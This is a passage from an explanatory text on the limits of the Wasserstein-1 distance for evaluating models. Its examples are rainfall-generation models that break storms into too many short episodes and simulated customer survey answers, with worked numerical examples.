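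Li and colleagues found the opposite fault in a model that generates each map separately. It reproduced rain intensities fairly well but broke the rain into too many short episodes, about 59 per month at each location with an average length of 1.03 hours. The radar showed about 32, with an average length of 1.56 hours. W1 cannot measure this error because it does not depend on the order of the maps. For flood forecasting, the difference between one long storm and several short showers can matter as much as the rain rates.

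The model's training loss also includes a sliced version of W1, with a weight of 2%, because the main loss alone produced too little heavy rain. Each training step compares only 20 maps, few enough for the small-sample bias to matter. The finished ensemble was slightly too narrow, as expected from that bias, but the study did not test whether the W1 term was the cause.

*Posterior Twins* (2026) uses W1 to compare simulated answers with those of real people, for companies that want to predict how customers will react to a product. Suppose that 10%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 20% of people choose answers 1 to 5, respectively. A simulation in which everyone answers 4 gets the most common answer right but has a W1 of 0.9 points. Another, with shares of 10%, 10%, 20%, 25% and 35%, gets the most common answer wrong but has a W1 of 0.15. The study found that in practice, too, a simulation can do well on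 one criterion and poorly on the other. A company planning its stock needs the whole distribution, while one choosing between two designs may need only the most popular answer.

On such a scale, W1 treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, though respondents may not see the steps as equal. W1 also does not depend on who gave which answer. If young and old customers were equally large groups and the simulation swapped their answers, W1 for the whole population would not change. Computing W1 separately for each group would reveal the swap, just as computing it by season reveals the reversed forecaster.
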